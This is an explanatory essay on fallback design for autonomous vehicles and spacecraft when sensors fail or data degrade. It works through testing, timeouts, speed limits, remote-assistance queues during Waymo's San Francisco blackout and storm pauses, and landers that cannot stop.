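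Test drives can reveal conditions nobody thought of, but only if those conditions occur often enough. If a fleet drives N miles without a certain kind of accident, its engineers can be 95% confident only that the rate of such accidents is below about 3 per N miles. To show that collisions like the one in San Francisco are rarer than Cruise estimated, a fleet would need to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles without one.

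Excluding a condition from the operating limits helps only if someone or something can detect it. A car can follow limits on place and time with a map and a clock, but a rule against driving in dense fog requires a fog detector. Like any other sensor, that detector can miss what it is meant to detect or raise false alarms.

### Cutting and corrupting data on purpose

Testers can alter the data between a sensor and the software, in a simulator or on a closed track, to see how the system responds without waiting for real fog. Cutting off the data simulates a fault, which falls mainly under ISO 26262. To test for the hazards covered by ISO 21448, they can degrade the data as glare or rain would. The table shows tests modelled on cases from earlier sections.

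| Change to the data | Desired response | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one image and give later ones the wrong times | Detect the timing error | Ingenuity's sixth flight |
| Remove all ground features for twelve seconds | Increase the uncertainty and start the fallback | Ingenuity's last flight |
| Hold a rotation sensor at its maximum for a second | Interpret the reading as "at least this fast" | Schiaparelli |
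| Raise the measured altitude by 3 kilometres and keep it there | Check the new readings against one another and a map | ispace's lander |
| Reduce image contrast until the car ahead disappears | Warn the driver early enough to act | Tesla's crashes in poor visibility |

Testers can vary how long the data are missing to find the longest gap the system survives, then compare it with the longest gap they expect in use. They should also start the gap at different moments, because a single reading may be critical, as in the ball-catching task.

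These tests can be too easy if they degrade the data from only one sensor. Heavy rain affects a camera and a laser scanner together, and also makes the road slippery. If the testers blur the camera images and leave the laser data perfect, the software can rely on the laser in a way that it couldn't in real rain. The tests cover only problems that someone has thought of. They also show only how the system responds to a problem, so the designer needs other evidence of how often the problem occurs.

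### Timeouts and lower speed

The designer of a fallback first decides how long the system may rely on old data. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and takes ten readings a second, each with a 0.9 probability of arriving. The designer can set the fallback to start after any number of missed readings in a row.

| Missed readings before the fallback | Distance driven on old data | Average time between triggers with a working sensor |
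|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 m | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 8 m | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 10 m | 3 hours |
| 6 | 12 m | 31 hours |

Waiting for each extra reading before falling back makes needless fallbacks about ten times rarer, but the car drives another 2 metres on old data. The last column assumes that losses are independent, so clustered losses would trigger the fallback more often than it shows.

Often the best first response is to slow down. A car that can see d metres ahead should be able to stop within that distance, so its speed v should satisfy

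v × t + v² ÷ (2b) ≤ d,

where t is the reaction time and b the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car can drive at 82 kilometres per hour if it sees 60 metres ahead, but only 53 if it sees 30 metres.

The lower speed makes the journey longer and can put the car at risk of being hit from behind. If other drivers continue at 108 kilometres per hour in the same fog, they approach the slower car at about 15 metres per second. A driver who first sees it from 30 metres away has two seconds before impact. Slowing down also doesn't help if the software would make the same mistake at any speed. Waymo's car in San Antonio slowed down and still drove into the flood.

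### Braking for nothing

A system that slows down whenever it is unsure will sometimes slow down on a clear road. The US inquiry into unexpected braking by Teslas provides some evidence of how much harm this does. Drivers complained that their cars lost 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed with no vehicle ahead, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). The regulator, NHTSA, closed the inquiry into 695,000 cars on 2 July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

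NHTSA had about 300 complaints when it opened the inquiry in 2022. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. NHTSA credited the drop to software updates from early 2022. Those may explain much of it, but complaints were still falling years later, so later updates may also have helped, and some drivers may have stopped complaining. We can't tell from the counts whether the cars also became less likely to brake for real hazards. NHTSA asked Tesla about that trade-off in its letter on Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, sent the day it closed this inquiry.

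Complaints rose after Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, but also after it announced a braking recall that year. Publicity can prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored, so the rise may not be evidence for radar in the dispute over camera-only cars.

The finding of low hazard applies to cars that slowed. None of those in the complaints came to a complete stop. Suppose a following driver on a freeway travels at 30 metres per second, needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The driver needs an initial gap of about 13 metres to avoid hitting a car travelling 15 miles per hour slower, but 109 metres to avoid hitting a stationary one. The closed inquiry therefore provides no evidence that stopping in a freeway lane is a safe fallback, or of how often cars do it.

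### A person's answer as a measurement

An autonomous car that can't resolve a situation can request help from a person. Like a sensor reading, the answer gives the car information and takes time to get. Waymo's remote staff give advice but don't steer, and the car can reject their suggestions, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). An answer normally arrives within seconds.

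Remote staff can answer only a limited number of requests at once. According to Waymo figures reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about 70 people are on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. This is enough as long as few cars need help at the same time.

A smaller team of ten people, each needing 30 seconds per answer, can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive per minute and few cars have to wait. At 18 a minute, the average wait rises to about 20 seconds because some requests arrive close together. A disruption could raise the rate to 30 a minute for half an hour before it returns to ten.

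| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 (surge ends) | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 45 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | None |

The queue lasts twice as long as the surge. A request made after ten minutes waits 5 minutes and delays each of the roughly 900 requests that arrive before the queue clears by 3 seconds, which adds 45 minutes of waiting for other cars. If each car's planner counts only its own wait, it underestimates the total delay from a request by a factor of ten.

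The team could handle the surge with 15 people instead of 10, but each would be busy only a third of the time on a normal day. The operator could also have the cars send fewer requests, which requires them to identify when an answer is worth the wait.

### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer.

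According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops and is almost twice the number of cars in the area.

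The harm to other people is clearer. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, including an ambulance that was delayed by 40 minutes. Emergency staff who called Waymo waited on hold for up to 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Their calls went into another queue with limited capacity, which the same event had filled.

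Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed and that the staff were overwhelmed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a loss of contact. Requests could overwhelm the staff only if many cars were still connected, so lost connections can't be the whole explanation, though they may have affected some cars.

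Staff size may not explain everything either. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 20 a minute if all the crossings took place in the six hours before the suspension. If each answer took one minute, seventy people could have handled 70 requests a minute, far more than enough even if every crossing had prompted a request. If each answer took four minutes, they could have handled only about 18. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the time per answer, and Senator Markey's office (2026) found a lack of transparency about remote staff across the industry.

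Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that managing the queue of requests poorly can make delays grow faster than having too few staff would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so if staff answered requests in the order they arrived, a line of cars could have been left waiting behind one. Staff could have cleared more cars by answering the one at the front first. Waymo later told the city that it had created a way to prioritize problems.

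### When asking is worth least

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there ask a person for confirmation less often. Asking is less useful during a blackout because the software's reports of dark signals are more likely to be right. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and a car's software mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A report of a dark signal then has only a 50% chance of being right, so a person's answer is useful. In a district where 90% of signals are dark, the same report is right 99.99% of the time. In the December blackout, cars therefore waited longest for confirmation that a signal was dark when they least needed it, though a person might still have helped with confusing traffic at the intersection.

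The mark on a dark region can also become outdated. If the power returns and the mark remains, the car will assign 99.99% confidence to a report that warrants 50%, and it may treat a red light as a dark signal. The mark therefore needs a timeout or regular checks against other data, such as reports from cars that detect working signals nearby.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would have helped in this blackout if the problem was a shortage of staff. They could not have helped a car that had lost its connection, so each car also needs a fallback that works without a remote response.

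Smith questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as a safe condition. Engineers classify a car as Level 4 if it can bring itself to a safe condition without human help, and as Level 3 if it relies on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3. Pulling over before the intersection would be a better fallback, but a free space may be hard to find in a traffic jam.

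Stopping is also more harmful when many cars do it at once. At least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). A test with one car would show whether it stops safely, but not whether a hundred stopped cars would block a fire engine.

### Pausing a fleet before a storm

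An operator can avoid many stops in traffic by taking cars off the road before conditions exceed their limits. Waymo tried this in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that the company watched a storm approach for hours and reduced its fleet, then paused the service shortly after 11 am. By the mayor's count, at least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but it doesn't protect the cars still on the road when streets flood.

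One car stopped in the lane with the least water, blocking the best route for other drivers. A passenger in another car said that staff needed half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. In February, Waymo had told a US senator that a special team could move a stopped car a short distance at 3 kilometres per hour, but had never done so outside training. If the passenger's account is accurate, either the team had since moved a car outside training or the car moved itself on the staff's advice.

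The operator has to pause early enough for the cars to get off the streets. Suppose that takes an hour, a needless pause costs 100 units, and cars caught in a flood cost 3,000. The operator should pause once the chance of a flood an hour from now reaches 100 ÷ 3,000, or about 3.3%. If it always pauses at that point, 29 out of 30 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. An operator that waits for a more certain forecast will seem more efficient on most days, but it will pause too late to clear the streets before a flood.

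Waymo acted earlier before the next storm, reducing the risk by giving up service. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company halted its cars at 4 am on 23 November because of the forecast and did not say when they would resume. The pause fell in Thanksgiving week and affected people who needed to travel for the holiday. Waymo had also just reduced risk by taking its cars off freeways in every state, after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways over incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites.

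### Systems that cannot stop

Some systems cannot wait safely. A rover on the Moon can remain in a certified hold because it is safe while parked, but a lander can hover during descent only as long as its fuel lasts. Its engine has to cancel the 1.62 metres per second of downward speed that lunar gravity adds every second. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, hovering for one minute uses about 3% of the lander's mass. Schiaparelli was falling towards Mars on a parachute and could not have returned to orbit.

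A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop when it loses a sensor, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. An underwater vehicle beneath an ice shelf can stop its propeller, but it will still drift with the current. The fallback for such a system has to continue the task with its remaining sensors or reach a place where stopping is safe.

When its sensors disagree, a lander could keep two estimates of its altitude, one that uses the altimeter and one that ignores it. For ispace's lander, these would eventually have differed by about 5 kilometres. When the estimate that ignored the altimeter reached zero and the lander had still not touched down, that would have been strong evidence for the other estimate. The lander could then have let itself fall and braked near the surface. This would have worked only if it had enough fuel left, because falling from 5 kilometres and braking at the last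 moment takes at least as much fuel as hovering for 79 seconds.

A sensor problem is much easier to handle if it is found before the descent, while the lander can still wait in orbit. The lander can't reverse the descent once it starts, so the designers can require working sensors and a check of the route against a terrain map first. They can't verify everything from orbit, however, because a short-range radar altimeter gets no echo until the lander is descending.
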